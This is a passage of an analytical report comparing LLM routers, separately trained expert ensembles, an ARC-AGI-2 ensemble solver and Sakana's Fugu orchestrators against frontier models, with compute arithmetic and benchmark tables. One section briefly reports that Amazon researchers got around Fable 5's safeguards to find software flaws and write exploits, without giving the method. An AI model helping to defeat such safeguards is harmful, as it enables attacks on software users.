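Other comparisons show the same plateau. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reports that Lu and others tested 21 routers on five benchmarks in 2026. The top five were within 0.22 percentage points of one another on average, and the best was 10 to 30 points below the perfect router. A simple nearest-neighbor router came first or second on every benchmark. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that Lu and others attribute much of the remaining gap to the routers' failure to learn which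 model is right on a particular question.

Lee analysed the gap between the best single model and a perfect router for 14 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered the same 294 questions twice, covering seven types of task in English, Korean and Hindi. Counting only questions answered correctly both times, the best single model solved 245 and a perfect router would have solved 274. Choosing a model for each task type narrowed this 29-question gap by 21, and allowing the choice to vary by language narrowed it by two more. Closing the remaining six would take a more sophisticated router.

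This seems to strengthen the case for routing but weaken the case for sophisticated routers. However, Lee chose the best model for each task type on the same 294 questions used for scoring, so some of the 21 are probably luck. Chance also changed 5.4% of the results from right to wrong or the reverse in the second run, although the settings were identical and supposed to remove randomness. Routers whose scores differ by a fraction of a point on one run may therefore be equally accurate.

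In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make comparisons between routers fairer with 8,400 questions in 44 categories. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of 42 models answered it correctly, and counted it as hard if four or fewer did. One of their measures is a router's accuracy divided by that of a perfect router with the same pool of models. This measure can make a router sound better than it is. The best router in *LLMRouterBench* reaches 79% on it, but using Qwen3-8B for every question reaches 74%. RouterArena's main ranking combines accuracy with cost. GPT-5, which counts as a router because it contains one, doesn't come first despite its higher accuracy. This ranking helps customers who want good value, but a high place in it isn't evidence that a pool of small models has a frontier model's abilities.

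For that question, the most useful figures are four tests that Li and colleagues gave both to the 20 small models and to GPT-5:

| Test | Best small model on that test | Avengers router | Perfect router over 20 small models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 78.9% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.6% | 65.2% | 79.7% | 85.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% | 84.3% |
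| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 71.3% | 70.0% | 93.9% | 88.5% |

The real router scored 17 to 25 points below GPT-5 on all four tests, and it never beat the small model that did best on each test. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the perfect router's high scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests. If twenty models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 88% of ten-option questions. Lucky guesses are far rarer on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, and on LiveCodeBench, where a program has to work. Even the perfect router would only have equaled GPT-5 on AIME, and it would have scored six points lower on LiveCodeBench. The AIME figures are imprecise because each test split had only 18 problems, and the small models were tested on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions while GPT-5 was tested on 3,000. But the pattern is consistent, and OpenAI has released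 stronger models since GPT-5.

Adding votes, as the original Avengers did, would narrow the gap, and so would using better small models. Qwen3-8B alone scored 76.7% on AIME with one answer, while the original ensemble scored 61.7% with ten votes. Part of the improvement from updating the pool with such models comes from the additional compute someone else used to train them.

### Models trained apart and combined when run

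Routers usually choose among existing models, but a developer could train a set of small models from the start to complement one another.

In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) sorted a large collection of text into clusters of related documents and trained a separate expert model on each cluster. All the experts started as copies of the same general model but exchanged no information during their separate training. They therefore didn't need fast connections between them, whereas ordinary training of one large model needs thousands of processors that constantly exchange updates over such connections.

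When the experts run, their predictions are combined for every token, which is different from sending the whole question to one of them. Each expert j gives a probability pⱼ for each possible next token. The ensemble's probability is the weighted average

p(next token) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The weight wⱼ is proportional to exp(−dⱼ²/T), where dⱼ is the distance from the text so far to the center of expert j's cluster. The temperature T determines how sharply the weights favor the nearest expert. Suppose three experts have squared distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and T is 0.2. The three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.011, so the weights are 72%, 26% and 2%. If the experts give the word "enzyme" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the ensemble gives it 51%. Running only the nearest few experts can save inference compute, and if only one runs, the ensemble becomes a router.

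Gururangan and colleagues compared the experts with one model of the same size as a single expert, at equal total training compute. If k experts with N parameters each share D tokens, each trains on D/k of them, and the total is

k × 6 × N × (D/k) = 6ND

which is exactly what one N-parameter model takes to train on all D tokens. At this equal budget, the experts predicted text better than the single model and also did better on tasks that give the model a few examples in the prompt. Meaningful clusters were essential to the gain, and the advantage of having more experts grew with the amount of training data. Splitting up the training therefore doesn't have to make the result worse. But the ensemble stores k times as many parameters, and running several experts per token takes several times the inference compute, so the comparison is equal only in training.

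FlexOlmo, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2025, applies the idea to organizations that can't share their data. Each data owner trains an expert on its own text, next to a frozen copy of a model that Ai2 trained on public data. The frozen copy gives the experts a common reference point, so they can work together later without being trained together. Ai2 then combines the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a gate compares the model's internal state with a vector that represents each expert's data and gives the closest matches the most weight. An owner can withdraw by removing its expert, without retraining.

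The largest version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for each token. Adding the experts improved on the public model by an average relative 41% across 31 tasks. FlexOlmo also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts that Ai2 trained on all the data at once, using the same number of training FLOPs. This is a harder test than the comparison with a single small model, because both models have the same kind of architecture. FlexOlmo only partly fits the definition of an ensemble used here, since its experts are trained separately but combined into one model.

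### Splitting training compute is different from saving it

In these experiments, separate training was at least as efficient as joint training. Neither result means that separately trained small models can match a model with ten times their combined training compute. To see the difference, suppose a developer trains ten models with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each:

- one small model: 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP
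- all ten: 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- one 70-billion-parameter model on the same 15 trillion tokens: 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total training compute is the same, but the largest single run is now a tenth of the size. With a hundred runs and the same total, it would be a hundredth of the size. This can matter a great deal for a rule that applies to one run at a time. A later section examines how laws add up separate training runs.

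The total does fall if the ten small models divide the data among themselves. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, each 7-billion-parameter expert would train on 140 billion, and all ten together would use 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what Chinchilla used. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained on all the text would use the same amount, and Gururangan and colleagues' experts outperformed this kind of model at equal compute. To save training compute relative to Chinchilla, the experts would have to perform as well as Chinchilla.

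Someone who builds a router from ready-made models doesn't pay to train them, but training them still took compute. Four of the ten models in the Avengers descend from Qwen2.5-7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, so the ten come from about five large training runs, followed by specialization that took less compute. If each of the five runs took as much as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, they took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is more than half of what it takes to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much compute the ensemble saved, if any.

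A shared starting model also limits how finely a developer can divide the training. If a general model takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and ten experts built on it take 5 × 10²³ each, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP, but the largest run is still 5 × 10²⁴. Using ten experts therefore only halves the largest run. Gururangan and colleagues' experts and FlexOlmo both depend on a shared starting model.

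## An ensemble that led ARC-AGI-2 for nine days

In late 2025, Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a solver that collects up to 29 answers to a puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model then reads the reasoning behind all the answers before the solver chooses among them, whereas a router has to choose a model before it has seen any answers. Land (2026) reports in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that the solver got 72.9% of the puzzles in the official test right, almost 19 points more than the best single model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, announced the result on 3 February 2026. By 12 February, an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored higher.

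### The puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the shapes look like spaceships with coloured particles inside them at the exhaust end, and the rule moves the particles out in front of the nose. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right, and the solver gets two guesses.

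The examples often fit more than one rule, and the new grid may contain something that none of the examples do. This makes answers hard to check. A solver can test a program on the example pairs, but a program that reproduces all of them may still fail on the new grid.

The leaderboard lists people at 100%, which means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the test's data that the average participant solved at most 53% of them.

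Combining entries already looked promising in the first contest, in 2020, on the original version of the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the newer version, the best entry solved 20% of the puzzles, while 49% were solved by at least one entry. To reach 49%, a combined system would have had to pick a correct entry for each of those puzzles.

### From 29 candidates to two guesses

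Land's solver handles each test grid in four steps:

1. Models produce eight candidate answers, some by reasoning about the grids as text and some by writing a program. If the candidates agree strongly, the solver skips the next step.
2. Further calls, including some that show the puzzle as a picture, bring the total to 29 candidates.
3. Three separate calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads the puzzle and the full reasoning of every candidate, including any programs and their output, and names a first and a second choice. It may also write a new grid of its own.
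4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the solver's guesses.

Suppose the judges rank grid A before B, A before C, and B before A. A then has five points, B has three and C has one, so the solver submits A and B.

The 29 candidates come from these models:

| Model | Text | Image | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
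| Gemini 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 also does all the judging. Land tried a panel with one judge from each company, but three GPT-5.2 judges did better. The system is therefore closer to one model called many times in different ways than to an equal combination of three models.

The pictures are slightly distorted on purpose. In early experiments, the models did worse with exact pictures, possibly because they went back to reading cell by cell instead of looking at the shapes.

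The judges compare the reasoning of all the candidates in one prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, which neither a reward model nor a vote does. Land first tried judging whether each candidate's reasoning was logical, but a logical rule can still fit only the examples. Land also tried looking for ideas that many candidates shared, but this favoured the majority, which is often wrong on the hardest puzzles.

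### Twenty points for twenty times the price

ARC Prize ran the official test on 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish. When it announced Land's result, the leaderboard included these entries:

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
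| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

The ensemble solved 24 more of the 120 puzzles than plain GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, a gain of 20 percentage points. It cost about 20 times as much, which works out to roughly $185 for each additional puzzle solved. The difference is too large to put down to luck, although the ensemble's score comes from a single run.

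There were cheaper ways to use more inference compute before turning to an ensemble. Raising GPT-5.2 from high to extra-high effort made it reason for longer and gained 9.6 points for 51 cents a puzzle. Switching to GPT-5.2 Pro at high effort gained 10.9 points for more than $14. Land's candidates already used the extra-high setting, so the ensemble's 20-point gain was in addition to the gain from longer reasoning.

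Land's abstract describes the 54.0% entry as a standalone Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper's leaderboard table shows that it belongs to Poetiq, a start-up. According to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*, Poetiq's software has a model generate, criticise, refine and verify a solution, without retraining the model. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31%, at $0.81 a puzzle. Poetiq's system scored 23 points higher, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. So one of Land's closest competitors also drew extra performance from an existing model.

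These prices are a poor measure of compute. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and Land thinks similar failures inflated the official bill. The public run cost $19.69 a puzzle, about ten times the price of plain GPT-5.2, and solved 76.1%. The official run also used a privacy mode that prevented the models from testing and correcting their programs over several steps, which might have lowered its score.

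### Finding a right answer and choosing it

The semi-private logs can't be inspected, so Land analysed the public run. Some of the 120 public puzzles have two or three test grids, which makes 167 in total.

| | Test grids | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate was right | 144 | 86% |
| The solver's two guesses included the right grid | 128 | 77% |
| The two most common candidates included the right grid | 120 | 72% |

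The last row follows from Land's comparisons. Having judges choose among the candidates solved seven more grids than a vote that submits the two most common ones, and having judges write new grids solved one more.

Most of the ensemble's advantage therefore seems to come from generating more candidates and taking a vote among them. If plain GPT-5.2 also solves about 53% of the public puzzles, the vote raises that by about 19 points and the judges add about 5. This estimate is rough because it mixes two sets of puzzles and compares whole puzzles with single grids. The judges were still good value, since they accounted for only 13% of the cost.

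On one puzzle, a judge's two guesses included the correct grid, which a vote would have missed. The puzzle's rule stamps a small pattern onto the grid at certain marked cells, but the examples don't settle what happens when a stamp would run over the edge. Twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight agreed on another wrong grid, and one was right, so a vote would have submitted the two wrong grids. The judge wrote that the candidates agreed on the stamping and that only the edge was in doubt, so it used one guess for each way of handling the edge.

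But the judges often sided with a mistaken majority. In another puzzle, water flows straight down in all the examples, but the second test grid has walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls. A judge noted the agreement and dismissed the few candidates that differed, including those that had handled the walls correctly. A vote would have missed 24 grids for which at least one candidate was right, and the judges recovered only seven of these.

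In one puzzle, a legend pairs symbols with colours, and the test grid allows it to be read either as in the examples or in reverse. Every candidate read it as in the examples, but the official answer reverses it, so no selection method could have found the right answer. The first eight candidates agreed so strongly that the solver stopped there. Land thinks more candidates wouldn't have helped because every model made the same simplifying assumption, although the image candidates never ran on this puzzle. The solver stopped early on 37 grids and got all but this one right.

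Writing new answers helped much less than it did for Mixture-of-Agents. The judges wrote a new grid 17 times, which solved one additional test grid. In that puzzle, T-shaped arrows determine which room changes colour. None of the 29 candidates was right, but some had the rooms right and others the arrows, and a judge combined them. A grid with one wrong cell scores nothing, so merging partly correct answers helps less than it does with essays.

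### How much came from different models

Presenting puzzles in different ways clearly helped in some cases. In one puzzle, the rule works like a magnifying glass that enlarges a small region. Seven of the ten image candidates solved it, compared with one of the eight text candidates and none of the 11 programs. In another puzzle, the solution follows a boundary around the grid, and only programs found it.

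All 29 candidates ran on 130 of the test grids. Land's counts of where the three approaches overlap imply the following coverage:

| Candidates | Grids with a right answer, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| 8 text | 84 |
| 10 image | 88 |
| 11 code | 95 |
| All 29 | 108 |

Adding the 18 text and image candidates to the 11 programs increased coverage by 13 grids. Eighteen more programs would also have produced some of this increase, but Land didn't run that comparison. Land also didn't test the ensemble without Gemini or Claude, so the paper doesn't show whether the second and third companies' models were worth including.

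Land acknowledges these limits. A full run cost about $2,400, so Land estimated each component's contribution by analysing one finished run instead of rerunning the solver without that component. The candidates always appeared in the same order in the judges' prompt, and a judge may favour answers near the beginning or the end. Land also used the public puzzles to adjust the mix of candidates and the judge settings, which probably makes the public figures somewhat too favourable. The official score is better evidence of overall performance because it comes from puzzles that weren't used during development.

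The best available comparison with a single model comes from Poetiq. Its system solved 75% of the public puzzles for less than $8 each using only GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Land's three models solved 76.1% for $19.69 each, a difference of between one and two puzzles out of 120. Both results are self-reported, but they suggest that a single company's model could achieve about the same result for less than half the price. This agrees with the Self-MoA experiments, in which repeated calls to the strongest model usually did as well as a mixture.

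The two systems also seem to offer conflicting evidence about revision. Land found that having one call write hints for the next, or splitting the work into finding the objects and then the rule, narrowed the range of ideas and made results worse. Detailed instructions on how to reason had the same effect, so the final prompt contains little more than the puzzle. Yet Poetiq's system is built around revising answers, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call such refinement loops the defining theme of that year's work on the test. Feedback may explain the difference. In the loops ARC Prize describes, the software repeatedly tests a candidate rule until it reproduces all the example pairs. The approaches Land abandoned passed on only a model's opinion, while the code candidates Land kept run their programs and correct them. Nobody has compared the two approaches at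 equal compute.

### How long the lead lasted

Other systems built on top of existing models have also led a version of this test and then been overtaken by a developer's new model. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports that OpenAI's o3 preview passed Berman's first record within two weeks. His later system had a model write, test and improve instructions in plain English. It held the ARC-AGI-2 record until Google's Gemini 3 models passed it, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

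| System | Score | Overtaken by | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, December 2024 (ARC-AGI-1) | 53.6% | o3 preview, 75.7% | two weeks |
| Berman, September 2025 | 29.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 45.1% | nine weeks |
| Poetiq, November 2025 | 54.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | three weeks |
| Land, February 2026 | 72.9% | upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% | nine days |

The dates for Berman's systems come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Poetiq's three weeks start with its own announcement on 20 November, which ARC Prize later verified, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

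The nine-day figure understates Land's lead because it counts from the official result, which came seven weeks after Land submitted the solver on 15 December 2025. Google and others were working on their next models during those weeks. A developer's system beat the solver about two months after submission.

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports the 84.6%, which ARC Prize verified, but doesn't specify how much of the improvement came from training and how much from additional reasoning. Deep Think also makes parallel attempts, so it used some of the same methods as the ensemble it overtook. ARC Prize had predicted in December that techniques like Poetiq's would move "behind the API", into the products that developers sell.

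Single models caught up soon afterwards. There's An AI For That, a site that collects benchmark results, lists mostly self-reported scores of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and 73.3% for GPT-5.4 on 5 March. GPT-5.4 is the most useful comparison because GPT-5.2 supplied most of Land's candidates. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 twelve weeks after GPT-5.2, and it matched the ensemble's score on its own. On this test, spending ten to twenty times as much on inference improved the score about as much as one new version of the model did.

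That can't be converted into training compute because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and because a new version also benefits from better data and methods. Some of the improvement may also be specific to these puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably included a lot of ARC material, but it couldn't say how much this had raised the scores.

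By July the best single models had little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4% for that model on the semi-private puzzles. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at what The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls a negligible cost per task. Land had predicted that the same design would score higher with stronger models, but that its lead over the best single model would shrink.

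The first half of that prediction has some support. The company Noemon reports that its system, which combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with revision, voting and a judge, scored 92.5%, but on public training puzzles that a model may already have seen. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, lists 97.9% for a system from Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one from Imbue. These second-hand figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that a system built on the newest model can often outscore that model for a while. Developers have to rebuild this advantage with each release, and it can't exceed the few points between the newest models' scores and 100%.

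Land's result is strong evidence that an ensemble can beat its best member by a wide margin, at least when it can use much more inference compute. It is weak evidence about small models, because all three components were frontier models that already solved 31% to 53% of the puzzles. The closest test of a low-compute combination was the 2025 contest, which limited each entry's computation. The winning team, NVARC, combined a model that continued training on the test puzzles with components based on a network of only 7 million parameters. Its entry solved 24% of a separate private set of similar difficulty, at 20 cents a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5, the best ordinary model that ARC Prize had verified when it announced the winners, solved 37.6% by itself.

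## Sakana Fugu: a trained orchestrator compared with restricted frontier models

Land decided by hand how many answers each model would write and which model would judge them. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, trains models to make such decisions. On 22 June 2026 it released two, Fugu and Fugu Ultra, which direct models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but look to customers like a single model. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, puts Ultra "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, and promises frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The US government had cut off foreign access to Fable 5 ten days earlier.

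### The 18-day restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable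 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls on frontier models.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic replied that most of its models could have produced the same results. In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. It began restoring access the next day. ITPro reports that Anthropic had blocked most uses of Amazon's workaround and offered the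 government more early access to new models.

The restriction therefore ended eight days after Fugu's launch. It never named Mythos Preview, the earlier model in Sakana's comparison, although that model wasn't open to the public either.

### TRINITY and Fugu: choosing one worker at a time

Fugu grew out of an earlier system from the same company. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters to coordinate seven much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. As a language model reads text, it computes a hidden state at each position, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. TRINITY adds a small layer, called a head, that turns one hidden state into a score for each of the seven models and for each of three roles:

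- A thinker plans or criticizes.
- A worker carries out part of the task.
- A verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision.

The chosen model replies in the chosen role, the software adds the reply to the transcript, and the coordinator chooses again. The loop ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. The coordinator doesn't have to solve the problem itself, and the software ignores any text it writes. Training therefore changes fewer than 20,000 parameters, about 10,000 in the head and the rest in scaling factors inside the small model.

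Xu and colleagues trained these parameters by evolutionary search. Each round makes about 32 slightly different versions of the parameters, tests each in 16 complete runs, and blends the most successful ones into the starting point for the next round. The only feedback the search requires is whether each final answer was right. On LiveCodeBench, the trained coordinator reached 61.5%, while one trained by a standard form of reinforcement learning with a comparable budget reached 25.3%.

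Those runs limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. Without the limit, TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5, its best worker, scored 83.8%. Much of this gain seems to come from extra turns, since TRINITY scored only 82.3% with a limit of two turns. The gains were small on tests outside its training. TRINITY led the best single model by 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on a coding test. On AIME, it scored 50.0% and the best workers scored 46.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In much of the work on teams of agents, the teams tend to lose to a single model at equal budgets, but TRINITY still beat its workers on the four tests from its training domains when the workers could write five times as many tokens.

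Fugu drops the three roles and only picks a worker, which makes each decision faster. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, every worker answers each training question several times, and the software records its average success r. Fugu then learns to give worker j a probability proportional to exp(rⱼ/τ), with a temperature τ like the one in Gururangan and colleagues' ensemble. If three workers succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and τ is 0.3, the target probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. These targets teach Fugu how close the workers are to each other, information missing from a label that names only the best one.

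The second stage uses TRINITY's evolutionary search on whole tasks from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, with a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Some models plan well but use tools poorly, which single questions don't reveal.

Fugu is thus a router, but it can choose again at every turn, after seeing what the last worker did. In one task, GPT-5.5 started to merge two versions of a program and hit a conflict. Fugu then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which found that neither version contained the correct rule and worked it out from scratch.

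### Conductor and Fugu Ultra: writing a plan for several workers

Ultra builds on a different system, called Conductor. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a complete plan of up to five steps. Each step contains a worker's number, an instruction in plain English, and a list of the earlier results that the worker may read. For a problem about counting certain parts of a list, Conductor assigned one model to devise an efficient method, then another to write it up in Python.

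Training used reinforcement learning on 960 problems. A plan that the software can't parse earns 0, a valid plan that leads to a wrong answer earns 0.5, and one that leads to a right answer earns 1. Conductor writes several plans for each problem, and training compares each plan's reward with their average. If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the other two stay about as likely as before.

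Over seven tests, Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5, its best worker, averaged 74.8%. Using the best worker for each test, chosen in hindsight, would have given 75.8%, so about one point of the gain could have come from good routing. Part of the remaining 1.5 points came from the wording of Conductor's instructions. A 3-billion-parameter version of Conductor learned to use the same workers in the same proportions, but the larger version wrote better instructions and scored higher.

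The advantage shrinks when the workers can reason for longer. On AIME, GPQA Diamond and BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, Conductor beat the best single model by an average of 9.6 points under tight limits on reasoning and output, but by 4.3 points when every model had its full budget. Some of the gain from the extra calls evidently comes from thinking time that a worker could also have used alone.

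For Ultra, Sakana AI trained a model in the same way with newer workers, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and let them use tools. Once the workers had tools, those that could see everything the first one had done tended to follow its path and contribute little of their own. So within a plan, each worker sees only its own actions and the results that Ultra shares with it. It can also see the tool use from earlier plans in the same conversation, so it doesn't have to find the same files again.

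Ultra can also combine partly correct answers. On a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, Gemini got a defense statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. In a second call, Gemini read both attempts, kept the correct part of each and got the right answer.

### The scores against the workers

Sakana AI compares both systems with the three workers at their highest reasoning settings. The last column gives Ultra's lead over whichever worker did best on that test:

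| Test | Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | +2.4 |
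| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | +0.2 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | +1.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | −1.0 |
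| MRCRv2 (finding facts in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | −1.2 |

Ultra beats every worker on seven of the 11 tests, mostly in programming. It averages 74.4, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the best single worker, and 72.8 for a table that assigns each test its best worker in hindsight. Its lead over the table is about 1.5 points, the same as Conductor's. Fugu averages 71.9, which is better than any single worker but worse than the table. The routers of small models also failed to beat such a table. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu scored ten points below Opus 4.8, although it could have chosen that worker every time.

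Sakana AI ran Fugu and Ultra itself but took nearly all the other models' scores from their makers or from public leaderboards. Before scoring its own systems on SciCode, it updated software packages that had caused the test to reject valid solutions, but it doesn't report rerunning the workers with the same fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, it used a deliberately simple agent program, while the workers' scores came from their makers, so the difference in setup could favor either side. OpenAI also found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, which makes a 4.5-point lead hard to interpret.

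LiveCodeBench Pro is a better comparison, because Sakana AI ran the workers as well as Ultra. Ultra leads by 2.4 points on it, about half its lead on the ordinary LiveCodeBench. In another test with a shared set-up, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Over three runs, Ultra's final error averaged 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Sakana AI calls the advantage consistent, but the gap of 0.0007 is smaller than the variation between runs of either system.

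Ultra did much better than the single models at writing a program to recover the reading order of old Japanese letters, in which the characters are scattered across the page. It scored 0.776 over 25 pages, where 1 is perfect agreement with an expert, while the best single model scored 0.642 using the same search method. This gain is more convincing, although it comes from one small data set that the company made for this test.

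None of these tests gives the single models as much inference compute as Ultra uses. Ultra can call up to five workers, and on longer tasks each worker can make any number of tool calls.

### How far the comparison with Fable 5 goes

Sakana AI leaves Fable 5 and Mythos Preview out of the table and shows them only in charts, as one combined rival with the higher of the two scores wherever both exist. That makes the rival harder to beat, which counts in Sakana's favor. The company claims a win on GPQA Diamond, but a score of 95.5% leaves little room to distinguish strong systems. Ultra beats Gemini 3.1 Pro alone by about two of the test's 198 questions. The rivals' scores come from Anthropic where possible and otherwise from leaderboards and other third parties, so the claim that Ultra matches them relies on separate test runs.

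The first outside trials were less favorable. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, called Ultra "incredibly slow" and found its results fine but worse than Fable's, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026). His usual coding tests took 30 minutes. Other users thought Ultra reviewed code about as well as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 but was weaker at designing interfaces. One user had Ultra and Opus 4.8 recreate a simple video game. Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Opus's version. These individual impressions from the first days after launch are weak evidence, but they suggest a gap between benchmark scores and everyday use.

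Sakana AI argues that orchestration can improve performance without more training compute. The results support this in a limited sense, since someone with access to three frontier models can do slightly better by combining them, and training the orchestrator takes very little compute. But Fugu, like Land's ensemble, relies on frontier models. The most recent of these, Opus 4.8, came out only twelve days before Fable 5. Fugu's results therefore provide little evidence about small models.

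The promise about export controls has a similar weakness. Fugu offers useful protection against losing a single provider because it can send work to the others. However, the three named workers all come from American companies, and the Commerce Department could restrict them as it restricted Fable 5. The Decoder notes that Fugu's options shrink if several providers cut off access at once. Sakana AI plans to add open models and models of its own.

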